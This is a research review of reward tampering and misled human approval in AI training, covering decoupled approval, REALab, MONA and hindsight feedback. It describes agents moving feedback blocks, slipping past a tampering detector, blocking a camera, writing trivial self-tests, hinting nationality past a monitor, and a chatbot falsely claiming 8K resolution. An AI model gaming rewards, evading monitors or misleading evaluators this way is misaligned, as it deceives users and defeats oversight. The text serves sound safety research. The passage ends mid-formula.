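Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a related case that arose by itself. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to its training for an optional, playful "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The reward used to train that personality tended to be higher for responses that mentioned these creatures than for other responses to the same task.

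The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and to later models through training data that earlier ones had written. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The case shows that an unwanted habit can accompany a trait that developers meant to reward, and can spread through a model's own outputs. But OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward signal that favoured the words, and doesn't say that the signal came from human comparisons. The case is therefore only partial evidence that the process Hahm and colleagues describe happens in practice.

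### What a preference label leaves out

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference dataset usually contains the prompt, the two responses and a label for the winner, often with a time stamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. It usually leaves out how long the rater had been working, what she had just read, whether she had taken a break and how heavy her workload was.

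These conditions matter if they push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20 per cent of labels and makes one kind of reply 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels. A reply of that kind that would otherwise win half the time then wins 53 per cent of the time, and a reward model that fits this exactly scores it 0.12 points higher than the alternative. Collecting more labels makes the 53 per cent estimate more precise but does not correct the shift.

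Training can turn that small lead into a large one. By their formula, training multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, even odds become about 3.3 to 1. Testing the reward model on further labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem.

Nobody has shown that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Their numbers are illustrative, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators. But their account of the missing information doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

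Developers could ask evaluators to explain their choices, but the explanations may be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the time. One participant had chosen a response about why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the accuracy of the other, which said that Lucifer is a planet. People can therefore give a plausible reason for a choice they never made, but their original choices weren't necessarily careless, because they could no longer see the two responses side by side when they justified them.

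Wrong labels are also hard to notice, even when there are many of them. When Wu reversed a random 10 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Suppose four evaluators each prefer response A to response B. One compared them carefully, one believed an invented quotation in A, one was exhausted, and one liked the writing in A and ignored its advertisement. All four labels are identical, so no analysis of the labels alone can identify the misled approval. Asking a rested evaluator with the source text to judge the pair again could expose the invented quotation and the effect of exhaustion. It wouldn't expose the problem with the advertisement, because she would rightly prefer A too. The developers would first have to suspect the advertisement, then show her A with and without it.

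## Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one taken

Developers can't simply filter out approval that a system won by misleading someone, because a label doesn't show what produced it. Decoupled approval doesn't require them to identify misleadingly won approval. The system takes one action while the evaluator judges another, and training reinforces only the action she judged. If the action taken puts her in a generous mood, her higher rating reinforces whichever action she is judging.

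Uesato and colleagues published this method in 2020. It combines an earlier idea about what an agent should maximise with another about where its feedback should come from.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such agents approval-directed, as opposed to goal-directed agents, which choose whatever best achieves some outcome.

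A goal-directed chess program plays the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves its overseer considers good, so it won't play a brilliant move that the overseer would reject. Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected mistakes to do less damage with approval-directed agents. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will act half-heartedly, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to hide the error from its overseer.

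In one version of the proposal, the agent learns to predict approval from examples, and the overseer can rate any action at any time, including actions the agent never took. Christiano expected this agent to make no effort to manipulate the ratings, because it chooses each action based only on that action's predicted rating. He offered no proof and wrote that he wouldn't want to use this version where the stakes were high.

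### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) introduced the second idea. The paper first proved that no agent can reliably learn what its designers want if there is no limit on how feedback can go wrong.

One of their examples is a house robot that stands in the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has ten hours to spend on showering or baking cakes, and the sensor shows 1 for each hour in the shower and 0 for each hour of baking. These readings may be correct, or a fault may have reversed them, so that baking is really worth 1 and showering 0. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, so it has to behave the same way in both. Ten hours in the shower earn 10 if the readings are correct and nothing if they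 are reversed. Five hours of each activity earn 5 in either case, and no plan guarantees more.

The general proof has the same structure. An agent's regret is the amount by which its total true reward falls short of the best possible total. Take any world where rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let M and m be the best and worst totals that an agent could earn there in t steps. An agent that earns G has a regret of M − G. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, so the same agent earns t − G, while the best possible total is t − m. Its regret there is

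(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between best and worst shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since observed reward has no connection to true reward if any corruption is possible. A designer who wants a guarantee therefore has to assume something about how the ratings can go wrong, and the guarantee can be relied on only if that assumption is correct. The theorem doesn't mean that learning from ratings usually fails.

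They also proved a limit on treating ratings as evidence. In a family of tasks they constructed, an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible, even though only a few states give false readings. If nothing helps the agent tell false readings from true ones, it ends up preferring whichever reading its initial beliefs favour, and that reading may come from a corrupt state. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 point per step.

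### Feedback about somewhere else

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes this worse because the agent receives the reward for a state only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Under decoupled feedback, the agent can be in one state and receive a rating of another, randomly chosen state. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about showering.

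This doesn't avoid the impossibility result, because every state might still distort the ratings consistently. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states distort feedback. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it receives ratings of that state while in a state known to be safe, or if it receives them in more than 2q different states and takes a majority vote. If at most one state is corrupt, ratings from three states are enough, because at least two of them must be correct and therefore agree.

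The assumption suits broken sensors, which distort readings in one place but not elsewhere. It suits people less well, because someone with a mistaken belief about showers still holds it when she is in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational or mistaken evaluators probably require different assumptions.

### The algorithm

Uesato and colleagues apply decoupling to approval. The evaluator scores how desirable an action would be in the current situation, given the consequences she expects. Because her score already accounts for those consequences, the agent can choose each action for its immediate approval and ignore later approval, which is called myopic optimisation. This relies on the evaluator foreseeing consequences well, which is an assumption of the theory.

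The simplest way to stop an action from influencing its own score would be to score it before it happens. The agent would describe what it proposed to do, wait for a score and only then act. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical, since the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Their algorithm gets a similar benefit without the delay:

1. Start with a policy π, whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ.
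2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy. Separately, draw a query k from the same policy.
4. Take action a, which leads to a new state s'. The evaluator judges k, and the agent receives her approval in the possibly corrupted form c(s', k, δ(s, k)), where δ is her uncorrupted approval and c is the corruption function from the corrupt feedback MDP.
5. Add α × (observed approval) × ∇ log π(k | s) to θ, and return to step 2.

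In the last step, α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the policy more likely to choose k in state s. A higher score makes k more common. The action a affects the world, and possibly the evaluator, but training doesn't reinforce it. If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method, the type of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy's probabilities directly.

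In Everitt and colleagues' version, the queries are about states drawn at random, many of which the agent might never visit. Drawing queries from the agent's own policy in its current situation focuses the evaluator's effort on actions the agent is likely to take.

Uesato and colleagues point out a similar separation in current-reward optimisation, where the gridworld agent scored imagined plans that couldn't affect its real reward function.

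### Why the tampering cancels out

The proof assumes that corruption has the form

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s,

where s is the state in which the agent receives the feedback. Each state may add or subtract its own fixed amount, c_s, but it has to be the same amount whichever action the evaluator is judging. An agent that presses a button to increase its score by 10 would fit this assumption. So would an assistant whose flattery makes a user rate everything two points higher.

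Under this assumption the observed approval is δ(s, k) + c_s', so the average update, apart from the constant α, has two parts:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s' × ∇ log π(k | s)].

The first part is exactly the update that uncorrupted approval would produce. The second part contains the effect of tampering, and it disappears in two steps:

- The amount c_s' depends on the action a, while ∇ log π(k | s) depends on the query k. The algorithm draws a and k independently, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, E[c_s'] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].
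- The second of these averages is zero. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, weighting it by the probability π and adding up over all possible queries gives the total change in the policy's probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change.

The algorithm multiplies whatever tampering adds to the feedback by a factor that averages zero, so the addition has no effect on average. The effect does not average out in ordinary training, because the judged action is also the one that changed the feedback.

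A small example shows the difference. Honest work has a true approval of 1. Tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to all feedback. The observed approval then depends on both the action and the query:

| Action taken | Evaluator judges honest work | Evaluator judges tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training uses only the cells where the action judged is the action taken, so it compares 1 for honest work with 10 for tampering and reinforces tampering. Decoupled training uses all four cells. If the agent tampers with probability p, approval averages 1 + 10p for queries about honest work and 10p for queries about tampering. Honest work therefore leads by 1 point at every value of p. For example, the averages are 2 and 1 when p is 0.1, and 10 and 9 when p is 0.9.

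The proof is about averages, so a single update can still go the wrong way. For example, the agent may draw tampering as both action and query, receive a 10, and become more likely to tamper. These errors cancel out in the long run, but learning may take many ratings because the random 10-point bonus is much larger than the 1-point difference that training has to detect.

The algorithm also doesn't give the agent any aversion to tampering. In the example, the agent learns to be honest because the evaluator approves of tampering less than of honesty. If she gave both actions a 1, training would favour neither, and an agent that already tampered might continue. But she doesn't have to recognise tampering or penalise it specially, which is useful because people can't anticipate every form it might take.

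Now suppose the corruption in the example isn't additive, and tampering instead replaces every rating with a 10. Queries about honesty then average (1 − p) + 10p and queries about tampering still average 10p, so honesty's lead is 1 − p. It shrinks as tampering becomes more common but never reverses. If tampering flips the sign of every rating, the lead is 1 − 2p, and training favours tampering once the agent tampers more than half the time. An agent that starts out mostly honest would be safe in either case. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that weaker assumptions might suffice if the policy seldom chooses self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback for queries about themselves, but they didn't prove this.

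### A correction for Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the action and the query separately was not enough here, because both draws depend on a policy that changes during training.

Suppose training consists of two equally long phases. The agent tampers 90 per cent of the time in the first and 10 per cent of the time in the second, so tampering adds an average of 9 points to the ratings in the first phase and 1 point in the second. Queries come from the same policy, so 90 per cent of the queries about tampering fall in the first phase, when ratings are most inflated, and only 10 per cent of the queries about honesty do. Over both phases, the averages are:

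- tampering: 0 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2
- honesty: 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8

Honesty scores a point higher than tampering within each phase, but tampering scores more than 5 points higher overall. This is confounding, because the changing policy influences both what the agent does and what the evaluator judges, and so links the two.

An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, both phases carry equal weight for both actions, and the averages become 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering. The policy-gradient version needs no separate correction because ∇ log π already includes a division by the query's probability. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction and under the same assumption about corruption, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true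 approval. The estimates may stay too high, but they rank the actions correctly.

They ran each method 100 times on a task with the same payoffs as the example (1, 0 and a bonus of 10), with random starting estimates. Corrected Q-learning preferred the honest action for more than 80 per cent of the training steps in 98 runs. Without the correction this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never happened. With decoupled policy gradients it happened in 95 runs. In the other five, the agent started out so strongly inclined to tamper that it hardly tried anything else.

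A larger test used 1,000 random tasks, each with ten states and four actions, and corruption larger than the true rewards. A method succeeded if it earned more than 80 per cent of what the approving agent could earn. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in every task, and the same method without decoupling succeeded in 35 per cent.

### Ratings stored in movable blocks

Such tasks are tiny, and their corruption follows a formula. REALab, the simulator that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering, is instead a three-dimensional world in which the agent moves around and sees in first person. REALab has no protected channel for feedback. A program gives each rating by setting the distance between two blocks on the floor, the base block and the offset block, and the agent receives whatever distance is then between them. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object.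 Moving the offset block distorts the next rating, while moving the base block distorts all later ones.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the written rating and the received rating ever differed by more than 10. They compared agents whose feedback passed through the blocks with one that received its true rewards securely:

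| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

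The agent with secure feedback gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate presumably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Decoupled Q-learning tampered about twice as often, and Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the values.

Each figure for the approval-based agents is an average over two training runs. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, and returns by less than 1 point. The fall in tampering from 18 to 6 per cent is much larger than that variation, but the rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 isn't. So for policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering without a clear effect on how well the agent did the task.

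The blocks also suit the method fairly well because shifting the base block changes every later rating by the same amount, much as the proof assumes. Some agents in the experiment learned by imitation, so they received the number of an action to copy instead of an approval score. A constant shift makes that number refer to a different action, and when these agents had to read it from the blocks, their returns fell by half or more. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab doesn't satisfy their assumption exactly, so the good results are some evidence that the method tolerates small departures from it.

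### What myopic optimisation achieves alone

Most of the improvement in the table came before decoupling, when replacing standard training with myopic training on approval cut tampering from 78 to 18 per cent. The myopic agent gathered apples as intended until it came across a block, threw the block to get a high rating, and went back to the apples. It didn't go looking for chances to tamper, because walking towards a block earned it no approval.

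Whether that is enough depends on the task. A myopic agent may never learn to tamper if the best way to do the task never gives it an opportunity. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, every approval-based agent tampered in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling, while the agent with standard training tampered in 68 per cent. But the approval came from a network that had learned to penalise tampering, which may account for some of the difference.

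Myopia would offer less protection against tampering, and decoupling would matter more, if agents chose among larger actions. A robot that chooses one small movement at a time needs many steps to reach a block, and a myopic agent has no reason to take the first. An assistant might choose a much larger action, such as "organise the user's week", which could set off a long series of smaller steps that includes tampering. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve high-level actions, which people find easier to judge.

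### How the agent got past the detector

One agent in the table had standard training plus a neural network that Uesato and colleagues trained to detect tampering, using labelled examples of agents that tampered and agents that didn't. The agent lost more reward as the network's estimated probability of tampering rose, and the episode ended if that probability passed 50 per cent.

In advance tests on a standard agent it hadn't encountered before, the detector caught every episode with tampering. When added to the agent with secure feedback, it cut tampering from 6 to 2 per cent without ending any episode early.

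The agent trained against the detector still tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent it tampered without triggering the early end. Standard agents typically moved one block straight to its destination, but this agent alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It took longer to start tampering than the standard agent, so a developer who checked early in training might have concluded that the detector worked. The fixed monitors that Li and colleagues tested on language models failed in much the same way.

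A detector that catches every case would remove the incentive to tamper, but the agent can exploit any gap. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detection with decoupling, so that training at least doesn't reward the tampering that a detector misses. Developers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system.

### Approval from a trained network

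The approval in these experiments came from a neural network, not from people. Uesato and colleagues had already trained the network on the same task, with secure access to the true rewards. For each queried action, it estimated the total future reward and subtracted the average over all actions. The approval-based agents therefore learned from a network that could already solve the task, while the standard agent learned from individual rewards. This difference may explain part of the increase in return from 1.0 to 13.4. A developer who had such a network could simply use it to do the task, so the experiment can test what behavior the training rewards, but not whether the method is a practical way to build an agent.

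The agents also trained for about 100 million steps. A person who rated one action per second without a break would need more than three years to supply that much approval. Many of the agents stopped improving much sooner, and Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned a bowling video game and simple levels of Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those methods didn't use decoupling, though. Decoupling makes the evaluator's work harder because she has to judge what would have followed from an action that nobody took.

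The proof also assumes her uncorrupted approval is accurate. Decoupling can stop the agent from gaining by changing her ratings, but the agent will learn any mistake she would have made anyway.

### A later test with language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), partly on language models. As in Uesato and colleagues' method, an overseer judges how useful an action will be for the future, and training gives no weight to later rewards. But MONA has no separate query, so the overseer judges the action the agent takes.

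One test resembles the robot hand case. An agent in a gridworld is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to put a block in front of the camera and then push both blocks into the hole, for twice the reward. The myopic agent pushed in one block and stopped, because blocking the camera increased the reward only at a later step.

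In another test, a model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With myopic training it didn't, because the rewriting step was not rewarded for improving the later decision.

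The monitor may have contributed little to the hinting. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still only hinted at it. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this influenced the responses it produced during training.

They also tried a variant they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. Instead of asking an overseer to judge the rewritten application, they gave it to a frozen copy of the model and scored the rewrite by how good the copy's decision was. This removed any reason for the agent to cooperate with its future self, but the agent learned to cooperate with the copy, again by conveying nationality through tone. The result isn't evidence against Uesato and colleagues' algorithm, because the agent was still scored on the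 text it had written and there was no independent query. It does suggest that approval should come from someone's judgement of a plan and not from the plan's measured outcome.

That rule has a drawback. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, for the same reason that Christiano's chess player would give up its brilliant moves.

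In their formal analysis, they also find that a myopic agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current action, for example by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well. They list sycophancy among the problems their method can't solve, because a flattering reply earns approval in a single step.

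## When the answer being judged is what misleads the evaluator

Decoupled approval, like myopic training, can still reward a misleading answer. Two changes to the honest-or-tampering example show why. In the original example, tampering added 10 points to the next rating, whichever action the evaluator was judging, so honest work, with a true approval of 1, stayed ahead of tampering, with a true approval of 0.

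### Bonuses that favour one action

Suppose an assistant recommends an addictive game and adds a note claiming that such games sharpen the memory. The note makes the user think more highly of game recommendations, but doesn't improve their opinion of the assistant running errands. The recommendation is what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, because it specifically raises the feedback the user gives when asked about that action.

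In the example, the bonus of 10 now appears only if the agent has tampered and the evaluator is also judging tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, queries about honest work average 1 and queries about tampering average 10p. Decoupled training therefore favours tampering once p exceeds 0.1. With only two actions, the average push towards tampering is proportional to

p(1 − p)(10p − 1).

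An agent that tampers 5 per cent of the time will tend to stop, while one that tampers 20 per cent of the time will tend to do it more. The threshold is honest work's true lead over tampering divided by the bonus, so a bonus of 100 would lower it to 1 per cent. An agent at 5 per cent could still cross the threshold by luck, since it draws tampering as both action and query about once in 400 steps, and a few early rewards of 10 could be enough.

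Decoupling still helps here, since ordinary training would compare 1 with 10 whatever p is. The arithmetic fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their method can tolerate self-aggrandizing actions if the agent rarely chooses them. But with these numbers, a language model that already flattered people in a fifth of its replies would start on the wrong side of the threshold.

Suppose the evaluator is judging written answers, and an invented quotation in a wrong answer persuades her. She has to read the answer to judge it, and reading it misleads her. The wrong answer therefore gets the bonus in every query about it, whatever else the model has done.

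| What the bonus of 10 applies to | Average for the honest action | Average for the misleading action | Decoupled training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating given after tampering | 1 + 10p | 10p | honesty at every p |
| Ratings of tampering, given after tampering | 1 | 10p | honesty only while p is below 0.1 |
| Every rating of the persuasive answer | 1 | 10 | the persuasive answer at every p |

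In the last row decoupling does nothing, because ordinary training makes the same comparison of 1 with 10. The proof for decoupled approval breaks down at a specific point. It relied on the corruption depending on the action taken, while the factor ∇ log π(k | s) depended on the query k. If an answer adds an amount b_k to its own rating, the leftover part of the average update is

E[b_k × ∇ log π(k | s)].

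Both factors now depend on k, so their product no longer averages to zero. Its average points in the direction that increases the average of b_k, so training makes the model's answers more persuasive whether or not they are right.

Uesato and colleagues themselves call their assumption about corruption "too strong to hold in many real-world settings", and give self-aggrandizing actions as the case that violates it. They also assume that the evaluator's uncorrupted approval is accurate. A persuasive wrong answer falls outside their guarantee because it violates one of these assumptions, though which one depends on how we describe it. If the evaluator would have judged correctly and the invented quotation changed her mind, the corruption depends on the query. If we count her mistaken verdict as her real opinion, the approval was inaccurate to begin with.

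Scoring each action before the agent takes it wouldn't help either. That works for moving a block, because the evaluator can judge a description of the move before the block moves. But if the action is showing the evaluator an argument, the proposal has to include the argument, so she has already read it when she scores it. A description such as "an answer that supports option B with a made-up quotation" would rightly get a low score, but whoever wrote it would have to know that the quotation was made up and be willing to say so.

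What remains is to change what the evaluator knows, or when she gives her judgement. Three proposals from 2025 do this in different ways.

### Approving a plan before its results are known

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on loan applications, credits an action only with

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

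Farquhar and colleagues target what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward and no single step is enough. In their gridworld, a simple case, the agent can block the camera before pushing boxes into the hole. The grid is usually four by four, with two boxes, and an episode lasts up to 50 steps. The agent receives 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step.

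Suppose the agent needs 8 steps to push in one box, or 20 steps to block the camera and push in both (the distances are invented). Pushing in one box earns 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, while blocking the camera and pushing in both earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, each step is trained only on its immediate reward plus approval. Approval in this experiment was the score that an agent following the intended plan would still expect to earn. A step towards the hole leaves 7 steps to go and gets 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92. A step towards blocking the camera leaves 9 steps to go and gets 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90. The step towards blocking the camera therefore scores lower, and the point for the second box comes too late to count towards it.

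The trained agents behaved accordingly, including in a version with neural networks that Farquhar and colleagues ran ten times for each method. They also applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the trick in about as many training steps as it took to learn the right behaviour from scratch. They then varied how many steps ahead the training optimised. Longer horizons made the trick more likely, but the horizon could safely be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer wouldn't normally know how many steps the shortest trick takes.

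The overseer in this gridworld was unusually good because its approval came from a solved version of the task. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. With some choice of horizon, the agent still performed well without using the trick, but a fully myopic agent often failed the task when the noise was heavy.

### A model that writes its own exam

Another of Farquhar and colleagues' environments is closer to a case where the answer misleads the evaluator. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was mainly the share of these tests that it passed. The model could therefore choose how easy the tests were, whereas Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing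 two easy tests that came with the problem.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training exploited this freedom. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that the models hadn't seen.

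The set-up encouraged the trick somewhat. Longer programs lost points, so returning the list unchanged scored slightly better than sorting it. Farquhar and colleagues also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it solved the problems too well to learn anything from training. They think this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

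In the loan environment, a decision earned 1 point if it matched the label and lost 1 if it didn't. A model that relied on cash flow and ignored nationality could match the label at most 70% of the time on average, for an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score, and ordinary training exceeded it. A developer who compared only the scores would have chosen the model that broke the rule.

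MONA does not help with a single misleading answer. If a chatbot answers one question and gets one rating, there are no later rewards to leave out, so MONA has the same objective as ordinary training. In the second step of the programming environment, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected output without solving the problem. This trick needs no preparation, so MONA would reward it if the scoring did.

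Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are usually easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. For a long written answer, that might mean rating one paragraph at a time, so that the model can't get credit in the first paragraph for a deception it completes in the fifth. But an invented quotation fits in one sentence, and an evaluator without the source can't check it however short the step is.

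Better-informed overseers can be misled too. Farquhar and colleagues imagine replacing the overseer of the loan summaries with a prediction market, where people bet on how well the decision will score. Traders might notice the hidden hint about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders liked it. Traders can be experts at predicting scores without being experts at judging whether the model deserves them.

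### Rating an answer after seeing where it led

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) and let the evaluator see consequences before she rates the advice. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction of how the advice will turn out, and that the conversation can distort this prediction. A rating given after the outcome doesn't depend on a prediction in the same way. A language model simulates the outcomes, since waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

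The main test is a shop with ten kinds of product. In each conversation, a customer chooses between three items, each with a price and eight features. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the full list of features. After the conversation, the customer buys one item or none. With immediate feedback, the customer gives a rating at this point. With hindsight feedback, the customer gives the rating after learning something about the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.

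Liang and colleagues scored each customer's outcome using a measure they call true utility. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys an item that fails the requirement. If the item meets the requirement, the score is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 scores 0.8.

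They trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons in which Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, played the customers. The same large model usually simulated the outcomes. The results for Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large model simulates outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model simulates outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

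Since no customer can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of them bought something that lacked what they had asked for. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback said two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said none of the three had it.

### What 200 people thought before and after

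Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the chatbots. Half used one trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with direct preference optimisation. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

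| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This closely resembles the case of the two flight assistants, who each got a 9 from a traveller who didn't know about the baggage fee. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so a survey at the end of the conversation would not have shown the difference between them. Once people knew the facts, they withdrew much of their approval from one chatbot and none from the other. Here, real people applied the test for misled approval that the flight case suggested.

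The 200 participants saw only ten shopping scenarios between them, and the chatbots' replies had been written in advance. The differences are far too large to be chance variation between participants, but they rest on a small number of conversations. Participants also weren't spending their own money. A language model had supplied the ratings used in training, so people took part only in the test. The study therefore shows that a chatbot trained to please simulated customers can mislead real ones, which the experiments by Williams and colleagues left open for their own settings.

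The effects partly carried over to other tasks. On the hallucination questions in TrustLLM, a public benchmark, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44. Its accuracy was 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the shop and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

### When the simulation is wrong

The method can help even if the simulator isn't very accurate. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them.

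A chatbot can also exploit an error it didn't cause. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a cheap refrigerator will last ten years, when it really lasts three. Simulated customers who buy it will report that they are pleased, so training will teach the chatbot to recommend it. The chatbot doesn't need to lie, but real customers who follow its recommendation will have a broken refrigerator after three years.

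The simulated outcome must also be independent of the answer being judged, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. If the prompt included the conversation, a confident false claim about 8K resolution might reappear in the simulated outcome as a customer enjoying her 8K picture, and the hindsight rating would then be no better than the immediate one. In the shop example, the simulator does not need the conversation because the item's features determine the outcome. It would be much harder to simulate the result of advice about a friendship without including what the adviser said.

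The evaluator still remembers the conversation, so a chatbot might learn to say in advance that a poor picture usually means a faulty cable, so that a customer disappointed with her television blames the cable. Liang and colleagues didn't report this behaviour, but their method would reward it if it misled the evaluator.

Harm that comes later than the simulation also escapes. Liang and colleagues prove that the rewards beyond a horizon of N steps can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

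γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

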